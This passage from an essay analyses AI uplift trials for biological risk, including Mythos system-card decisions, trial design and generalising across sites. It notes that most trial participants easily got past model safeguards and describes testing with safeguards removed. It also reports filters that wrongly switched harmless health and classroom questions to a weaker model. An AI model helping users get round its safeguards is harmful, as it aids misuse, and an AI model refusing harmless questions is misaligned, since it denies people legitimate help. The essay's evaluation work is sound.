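For CB-1, Anthropic relied partly on tests of the model alone. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. On a virology test with images, it scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.221. Anthropic concluded that the model may have passed the threshold. These scores changed little in practice, because the company was already treating earlier, less capable models as if they had passed. It kept the same kinds of protection, including real-time filters that block dangerous requests.

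The CB-2 decision depended more on evidence from people. Experts worked with a version of the model without safeguards and rated its uplift on a scale from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). None of them gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists gave it a 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0.

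In another exercise, five biologists each spent 16 hours working with an expert LLM user to devise a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell which teams had a specialist, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model largely closes the gap in expertise. Five teams are too few to show that, and the card reports no results for teams without AI. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but such judgments can be unreliable, since the developers in METR's study were badly wrong about how much AI had helped them.

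Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not passed CB-2, citing the model's poor strategic judgment, few original ideas, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic still applied the same extra limits on risky biology research that it had chosen for the previous Mythos model.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with the decision but criticizes the evidence behind it. The ratings may have come from fewer than ten experts, and Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks. The lack of a disclosed outside assessment seems more serious to me, because the decision depends on how Anthropic weighs subjective ratings, and Anthropic also wants to sell the model.

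The next version, Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its system card as saying that no report from a similar exercise had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days. At eight hours a day, that is 120 hours instead of 16, or about seven and a half times as long. No group did the work without the model to test this estimate. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not pass CB-2 but asks what score would have counted as passing.

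A company that doesn't define its criteria before a trial can always find a reason why the latest score falls short. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* proposes defining them in advance. That would help, although companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, lists an updated threshold for new weapons.

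Setting a threshold too low also has a downside. Fable 5's biology filters often switched people with harmless health or classroom questions to a weaker model. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these switches by about 85 percent in the company's tests.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, face a harder decision because they cannot take a model back after releasing it. Before releasing Beam, Reflection gave 20 beginners either Beam or another open model and found no statistically significant difference. This comparison suits a release decision, since people can already download the other model. But a trial with 20 people could detect only a very large difference, and it would also find no difference if both models helped equally, even if both helped much more than the internet alone.

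### What separates a participant from an attacker

In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, most people who answered the written questions were staff whose hourly pay did not depend on their results. A real attacker might care much more about succeeding and might keep trying for months or years, while the trial allowed at most 13 hours per task. More time could increase AI's benefit, because the AI group's scores were still improving on most tests, or it could help people without AI catch up.

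The trials handled safeguards differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Anthropic removed them, so its results show what the model could contribute if its protections failed completely. RAND left them on, and refusals may partly explain why it didn't find uplift. Scale AI and SecureBio used models as released, and in 2025 about 90 percent of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. A model's filters can change several times a year, so neither removing safeguards nor leaving them on gives a stable estimate of uplift for someone using a public model today.

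No written trial includes getting materials, doing the laboratory work, checking that the product works, or avoiding the police. Graders judge a plan by reading it, so they may miss a flaw that would be obvious in the laboratory, or reject an unusual plan that would work. Overconfidence also only lowers a score in a written trial, whereas acting on a wrong answer in a real project could waste months. When participants with AI said they were 100 percent sure of an answer, they were right only about 45 percent of the time.

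There is a little evidence about who tries to misuse AI for biology. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research by scientists. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company was unsure of the scientists' aims and that one had wanted help with a grant application. Five cases can't show who the typical attacker is, especially since Anthropic may notice a scientist's detailed questions more easily than a beginner's vague ones. But these scientists look more like the participants in Anthropic's PhD trials than like the beginners.

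### Averages and a few capable people

A firm buying an AI assistant can sensibly use the average effect as a guide, because its total gain is that average multiplied by the number of staff. The number of successful attacks also depends on an average, but only among people who would attempt one, and a few of those people may account for nearly all of that average.

Suppose 1,000 people would attempt something dangerous. With or without AI, 990 of them have no chance of success. AI raises the other ten people's chance from 5 to 20 percent.

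average effect = (10 × 15 points) / 1,000 = 0.15 percentage points

expected successes = 10 × 5% = 0.5 without AI, 10 × 20% = 2 with it

No trial so far could have detected an effect of 0.15 points, even though the expected number of successes has quadrupled. If researchers randomly chose 77 of these people for an AI group, nearly half the time the group would include none of the ten who mattered.

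If AI helped strong performers and hurt weak ones, as it did among Kenya's business owners, a trial could show no average uplift even though the most capable participants became more dangerous.

The best result in a trial depends on how many people take part, just as the best of 13 JOBSTART sites was bound to look good. This limits the natural remedy of looking at the best plan instead of the average one, as Anthropic did when it stated that no plan was both highly uplifted and credible. The best plan from 33 biologists is weak evidence about the best from 10,000. Recruiting more people who resemble the capable few would provide better evidence.

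### Should trials test experts or beginners?

Some biosecurity researchers argue that the field has focused too much on beginners. They reason that experts ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so a model should become dangerous when used by experts first. By the time a trial shows beginners succeeding, experts may have had the same help for a year or more. The testers of Mythos 5.1 saw part of this pattern, in that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. Past attackers often had scientific training too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and a US government biodefense researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

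The main reply is that there are far more beginners. Suppose one person in a million would attempt mass murder with a biological weapon if they could. Among 300 million Americans that is 300 people, but among 200,000 with a biology PhD it is 0.2. Since

expected extra successes = number who would try × rise in each one's chance of success

experts would matter more only if AI raised their chance of success by over 1,500 times as many percentage points as it raised a beginner's. That sounds impossible, but it is true whenever the beginner's rise is practically zero, as it may be for any model that can't get a beginner through the laboratory work. The two sides may therefore both be right, about different stages of AI progress. The reply also assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack, which a handful of past cases can neither confirm nor refute.

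The written trials don't settle whether experts gain less from AI because they already know much of what it could tell them, partly because the answer depends on the measure. Beginners in the Scale AI and SecureBio trial went from about 5 to 17 percent, while Anthropic's biologists went from 37 to 64 percent. The beginners gained more in relative terms, since their score more than tripled and the biologists' less than doubled, but the biologists gained more points, 27 compared with about 12. The tests were different, so neither comparison is fair. OpenAI gave experts and students the same tasks, and the experts gained more, but the model was old and the differences could have been due to chance.

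The group in between, people with a science degree and some laboratory experience, may deserve the most attention. They can already do part of the work and may lack only what a specialist in a neighboring field would know. The biologists testing Mythos 5.1 thought it helped with that kind of knowledge. Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to attempt a dangerous design. The model contributed substantially, but the fellows needed their own expertise to ask useful questions, and graders rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible. No public wet-lab trial appears to have measured uplift for people with this much training, or for experts.

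## What carries over from a trial to deployment

A trial's result describes the people, places and tools in the trial. Someone deciding whether to buy an AI assistant or release a model needs to know about different people using a newer tool. Most of what went wrong when officials generalized from social experiments can go wrong with AI too. But two of the best-known lessons come from programs that stayed the same and eventually ended, while AI tools often keep changing and stay in use.

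The table compares the main cases. The last column gives the likely error from using the headline result to forecast the effect at a typical new site. This error is a judgment based on the evidence for each case, not a measurement.

| Trial | Sites | How they were chosen | What the control group could use | Follow-up | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN, judged by Riverside | 6 counties | Riverside became the model because it did best | Classes elsewhere | 3 years, later 9 | Too high |
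| JOBSTART, judged by CET | 13 programs | CET became the model because it did best | Other training | 4 years | Too high |
| Tennessee class sizes | About 80 schools | All in one state | Regular classes | 4 years, later into adulthood | Too high if a whole state hires at once |
| Head Start | 383 centers | At random, where applicants exceeded places | Other preschools | To third grade | Small then; too high where more preschools have opened |
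| Opower's first trials | 10 utilities | First to sign up | No letters | About a year | Too high |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 66 firms | Large firms willing to randomize | Other AI tools | Up to 6 months | Unclear |
| GitHub Copilot | 3 companies | Ran trials on their own staff | No Copilot at first | 6 weeks to 7 months | Unclear |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 developers | Experienced volunteers | Anything but generative AI | Each task only | Too low for newer tools |
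| METR's repeat | 57 developers | Willing to do some work without AI | Anything but generative AI | Each task only | Probably too low |
| Active Site | 1 laboratory | Set up by the organizers | Internet with AI blocked | 8 weeks | Too low for newer models; otherwise unclear |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | No separate sites | Mostly paid staff | Internet without AI | Up to 13 hours per task | Too high for laboratory work |

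Many predictions based on the social experiments were too high because people relied on the highest result. It is harder to tell whether estimates from AI trials will be too high or too low for deployment. Volunteers may gain more than typical users, which could make the estimates too high, but the tool is usually out of date by the time the results appear, which could make them too low.

### Warnings that apply to AI

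Site selection is as much a problem for AI trials as it was for Opower. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies. The median study had 110 participants, and most studies recruited whoever they could reach through partner organizations, social media or direct outreach. One researcher studying AI's effect on legal work used law students because practicing lawyers cost too much. Researchers studying misuse can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals instead. Recruiting more of these substitutes would make the estimated effect more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the effect is the same for practicing lawyers or real attackers.

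Use also varies widely when a tool is optional. At Active Site, participants' total use over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, suggests that results may depend more on the team that adapts and improves an AI tool than on the tool itself. If so, a school system that buys the software from a successful trial but doesn't hire comparable engineers may not get the same results, much like a state that copied Riverside's slogan.

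Control groups change faster in AI trials. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that the control group in a drug trial probably can't get the drug, whereas people in an AI trial can easily cheat. Active Site blocked AI use in its control group, but 4 of the 76 people in it still reported using AI occasionally. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The problem would be much larger in an ordinary workplace or school. CGD compares it to randomizing internet access in a country where most people are already getting online. Such a trial compares the tool the researchers supply with whatever people have found for themselves, just as the Head Start trial partly compared one preschool with another.

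An AI trial also has to follow people until the initial enthusiasm has passed, which took about two months in the Cursor projects, and long enough for any loss of skill to appear. None of the AI trials in the table followed people for much longer than half a year.

### Warnings that depend on the program

Unlike a class of 15 pupils, which is the same treatment today as it was in 1985, an AI treatment may change during its trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the AI group got ChatGPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the last session. Everyone in the group got each model at the same time, so the comparison with the control group remained fair. But the trial measured the effect of eight weeks of access to a changing set of models, most of them older than these two.

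Unannounced changes to a model do more damage than announced ones. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone who, while planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model refused more requests after an update. The study team could no longer get the earlier version. If the update had come partway through a three-month study, they might have compared participants who had in effect used different tools.

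Officials who admired CET could at least try to replicate it. A firm that buys AI at the end of 2026 will be buying newer models than those of mid-2025, so even a perfect replication of an old trial would leave open how much the newer models would help.

The usual pattern of fade-out also poorly predicts the effects of a tool that people keep using, though it is relevant when a student practices with a chatbot and then takes an exam without it.

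The difficulty of expanding a social program applies only partly to AI tools. California could not hire thousands of experienced teachers at once, but a software company can give its millionth customer the same software as its first. Helping people use the software is harder to expand, as the customer-support company with only two trainers found.

### Active Site's estimate for another laboratory

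Active Site's pooled estimate was that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval does not account for differences between laboratories, so anyone applying the result elsewhere needs a wider one.

Ratios are easier to work with as natural logarithms. The log of 0.74 is −0.30 and the log of 2.62 is 0.96. A 95 percent interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so

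standard error = (0.96 + 0.30) / 3.92 ≈ 0.32

Now assume that true effects differ between laboratories with a cross-site standard deviation, τ, of 0.3 on the log scale. The uncertainty about a new laboratory is then

√(0.32² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.44

The log of 1.42 is 0.35, so the new interval is

0.35 ± 1.96 × 0.44, or −0.51 to 1.21

As a ratio, this range is about 0.60 to 3.4. If 10 percent of beginners at the new laboratory would succeed without AI, between 6 and 34 percent would succeed with it.

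The τ of 0.3 is an assumption, because a trial at one site cannot show how much effects differ between sites, however many people take part. In the 59 welfare offices, τ was about nine tenths of the average effect, and 0.3 is roughly the same fraction of 0.35. But laboratories may differ from welfare offices, so the analysis should also check how much the answer changes with other values of τ.

| Assumed τ | 95% interval for a new laboratory | Chance that AI helps there |
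|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.60 to 3.4 | 79% |
| 0.6 | 0.37 to 5.4 | 70% |

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* interprets its upper limit as ruling out average effects above 2.6 times. This bound applies to another laboratory only if τ, the standard deviation of true effects across sites, is close to zero.

Recruiting more people at the same laboratory would not help much. Even if the trial had been large enough to eliminate its standard error, a τ of 0.3 would leave a range of 0.79 to 2.6 for the next laboratory, almost as wide as the published interval. Money for more participants would be better spent on more laboratories. The wider interval still applies only to mid-2025 models and the trial's simplified tasks.

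### From a trial to a whole firm

A firm that is considering an AI assistant can build its own forecast from three quantities:

average saving per employee = share still using the tool × saving per user at first × share of that saving that lasts

Suppose that in a trial elsewhere, 80 percent of staff used an assistant and each user saved 3 hours a week, an average of 2.4 hours per employee. A firm planning to deploy the assistant expects less use because its staff are less enthusiastic and it won't send reminders. These numbers are invented.

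| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share still using the tool after a year | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Hours saved per user at first | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Share of that saving that lasts | 50% | 70% | 120% |
| Average hours saved per employee | 0.3 | 1.05 | 3.4 |

The middle forecast is less than half the trial's result, even though it starts from the same saving per user. The last share can exceed 100 percent because the tool may improve or people may learn to use it better.

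It is unlikely that all three values would be low by coincidence, but they may be low together because people stop using a tool that saves them little time. The same link can distort the average. Suppose a firm has two departments of equal size. In one, 80 percent of staff use the tool and save 4 hours each. In the other, 20 percent use it and save 1 hour. Multiplying the average share of 50 percent by the departments' average saving of 2.5 hours gives 1.25 hours, but the true average is

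(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1) / 2 = 1.7 hours

The calculation needs the average saving among users, and most users are in the first department.

The firm can use a few months of login records to measure how many of its own staff use the assistant, which is better evidence than the average from 66 other companies. It still needs a control group to measure the saving per user, and time to see how much of that saving lasts.

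For an analyst of biological risk, the share of people who keep using the model is close to 100 percent, because someone determined to misuse it will probably continue. How much of the benefit lasts depends partly on whether the developer strengthens the model's filters.

### Reweighting a result for different people

When a new site serves a different mix of people, an analyst can reweight the trial's result to match. Suppose AI saves new employees 20 percent of their time and experienced ones 5 percent. A trial with equal numbers of each would report an average of 12.5 percent. For a firm where only a fifth of the staff are new, the forecast is

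0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%

Reweighting a trial's results to match a new site assumes that people with the same recorded traits would respond alike in both places. It also requires the trial to have included every kind of person at the new site, because reweighting can't make up for a missing group, such as people over 60.

Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005), in *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences*, tested the method on four welfare-to-work programs from the 1980s, in San Diego, Baltimore, Arkansas and Virginia. The programs cost between $118 and $953 per trainee and offered different services. For each site, the researchers matched every woman with the most similar woman at the other three, using traits such as education, number of children and past earnings. They then compared the earnings predicted from these matches with what women at the site actually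 earned.

They first checked the method on the control groups, as in the reanalysis of GAIN. Then they repeated the check on trainees, where differences between the programs could add to the error.

The predictions were fairly close for women who had worked in the previous year. For these women in San Diego's control group, predicted first-year earnings were within $181, or about 5 percent, of actual earnings. For women who had not worked, the error was $285, or about 28 percent. Pooling data from the other sites usually reduced the error. Using only Arkansas data would have raised it to $1,278 for San Diego women with recent work. Once the researchers had separated women with and without recent work, adding more traits made little difference.

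An error of 5 percent can matter because San Diego's program raised these women's first-year earnings by only about $290. Officials care more about this effect than about total earnings. The effect is the trainees' average earnings minus the controls', so errors in predicting the two averages can cancel out. The next table shows how often they did among women without recent work, whose earnings were harder to predict. A positive error means that women earned more than predicted from the other sites, and the error in the effect is the trainees' error minus the controls'.

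| Site | Error for controls | Error for trainees | Error in the effect | Measured effect, first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | +$285 | +$326 | +$41 | $360 |
| Baltimore | −$523 | −$492 | +$31 | $190 |
| Arkansas | −$678 | −$333 | +$345 | $330 |
| Virginia | +$478 | +$289 | −$189 | $70 |

Predictions based on the other sites would have been close to the measured effect in San Diego and Baltimore, even though they would have been wrong about earnings. In Arkansas they would have shown no effect at all, and in Virginia an effect almost four times too large. The measured effects are imprecise, so some of these errors may be due to chance. But an official in a fifth place would not have known whether to expect a prediction as accurate as San Diego's or as inaccurate as Arkansas's.

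A World Bank blog post describes how Carlos Flores and Oscar Mitnik later extended the method to draw on many sites at once. With many sites, researchers can also test how much of the variation comes from the people served. In *Is It Who You Are or Where You Are?*, Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2023) reweighted all 59 welfare offices to the same mix of people, using 23 traits. If the offices' effects had differed mainly because of whom they served, reweighting should have made the effects more alike. Instead, the estimated τ for employment rose from 5.5 to 6.0 percentage points, a change well within the margin of error. This fits Bloom and colleagues' earlier analysis of the same offices better than it fits Dehejia's conclusion that participants explained most of the differences between GAIN sites.

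Reweighting also makes estimates less precise, because it relies heavily on the few people who resemble the target population. The median office had 729 participants, but after reweighting its estimate was only as precise as one from about 181. In simulations with 15 or 20 sites and smaller samples, Lu and colleagues found that the method lost much of its advantage over making no adjustment.

Traits of places may matter more than traits of people when predicting results in a new setting. *From Local to Global* (Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, 2015) used census data from around the world to repeat one natural experiment 166 times, measuring how the sexes of a family's children affect whether the parents have more children and whether they work. Information about places improved predictions for other settings more than information about individuals did. But an analyst needs at least two sites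 to estimate how a trait of places changes an effect, and two sites allow at most a straight-line estimate.

Reweighting has the same limit in AI trials. In the 66-firm Copilot trial, a worker's employer predicted their use of the tool better than their earlier habits did. Reweighting by workers' habits would therefore miss much of the difference between firms.

It is also unclear which personal traits change AI's effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* identifies skill with AI and knowledge of the subject as the most likely ones. Active Site tested for this in its cell-growing task and found no clear sign that earlier experience with AI or biology made a difference. But by the guidelines' estimate, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing for the effect itself, so the trial could easily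 have missed such a difference.

### Designing trials that generalize

Many more AI trials are coming. CGD found that AI projects made up about one in five trials added to two economics registries in 2026, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. Anthropic has committed $200 million to large trials, though not all of them will study AI. How useful the results are elsewhere will depend on decisions researchers make before recruiting anyone.

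Choosing sites at random would do the most to reduce site selection bias, but none of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires it. Researchers who follow them would define the population they want to learn about, compare it with their sample, and state where the results should not be applied. These steps would prevent some careless claims, but they wouldn't make a convenience sample more representative. The guidelines also call for τ², defined there as the variance of individual effects, but a reader planning for a new site needs the variance between sites.

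Randomizing the order of a product's release is a more practical way to include many sites. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noted that companies often introduce products in phases anyway. If a company chose at random which customers got a new feature first, the early customers would resemble the later ones, and both groups would include firms that would never volunteer for a study. The comparison ends once everyone has the feature, so the phases need to be long enough to measure its effect. Six weeks was too short at the unnamed manufacturer in the GitHub Copilot trials.

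*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends that new claims about AI's effects meet a threshold of P below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. For an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, the size it suggests planning for, a trial would need roughly 170 to 300 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of meeting that threshold. That is about 70 percent more people than the usual threshold requires, and far more than the median study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had. The stricter threshold would prevent some false alarms, but in biology a missed danger could be much worse. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its advice improves research.

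Recording model versions takes relatively little effort and has few drawbacks. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee researchers access to a fixed version for the length of a study. CGD proposes a public registry that would list the models, usage and costs of every AI trial, along with early results and failed pilots. A fixed version makes a result easier to interpret, but it also means participants finish the study with an older model. If the aim is to learn what people can do with whatever is available, it may be better to let the models change and record the date of each change.

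CGD also recommends the economist John List's idea of adding a third group to a trial, alongside the control group and the group that gets the best version of a program. The third group gets the version that would be affordable at scale. For AI, that might mean a cheaper model, or support from an ordinary official instead of the research team. Kenya's trial of contract teachers similarly tested government management alongside a charity's, and who managed the program affected the results.

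When researchers register forecasts before a trial, readers can judge whether its result should change anyone's mind. Active Site's forecasts made this possible for one laboratory. Researchers could also use the first trial to forecast the result at a second site, and publish that forecast before the second trial begins. This would be a forward-looking version of Hotz and colleagues' test. Comparing a few dozen such forecasts with the actual results would show how wide the intervals for new sites should be.

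### Are trials too slow for AI?

An AI company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. CGD calculates that AI trials are planned to last an average of 11.3 months, long enough for more than three generations of leading models. A trial that started when a model came out would therefore usually end after newer models had replaced it.

In the post for METR about the Active Site trial, Luca Righetti agrees that testing every release this way is not feasible. Righetti proposes a trial every six months, with companies relying on faster tests in between. If a trial found more uplift than expected, companies could tighten the safeguards on models already in use. In a period of high risk, a trial could run continuously and recruit new participants as new models came out. Filters can take months to build, so Righetti argues that companies should develop them before a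 trial shows they are needed.

Some results also stay useful after the tested models are no longer in use. The success rates in Active Site's control group do not depend on any model, and they give later trials a baseline whose value experts had disagreed about.

Comparing each new model with the previous one, as METR did in its fixed-task pilot, also makes recruiting easier. Suppose one trial finds that people work 1.2 times as fast with an older model as with no AI, and a second finds that they work 1.5 times as fast with a new model as with the older one. Then

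new model compared with no AI = 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8

The multiplication works only if the two trials use similar people and tasks, and each additional link adds its own error.

Trials can also be shorter. CGD describes an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone that tested an AI tutoring program on more than 1,700 students and found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations. Eight weeks is enough to tell whether a tool helps at first, but the trials of job training and preschool show how much effects can change later. Researchers running a short trial could publish the first results immediately, keep the two groups separate, and test the students again a year later.

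None of this helps much with the release of an open-weight model, which a company can't reverse. The company would have to run the trial before the release, and waiting even a few months is a serious disadvantage when competitors are constantly releasing new models.
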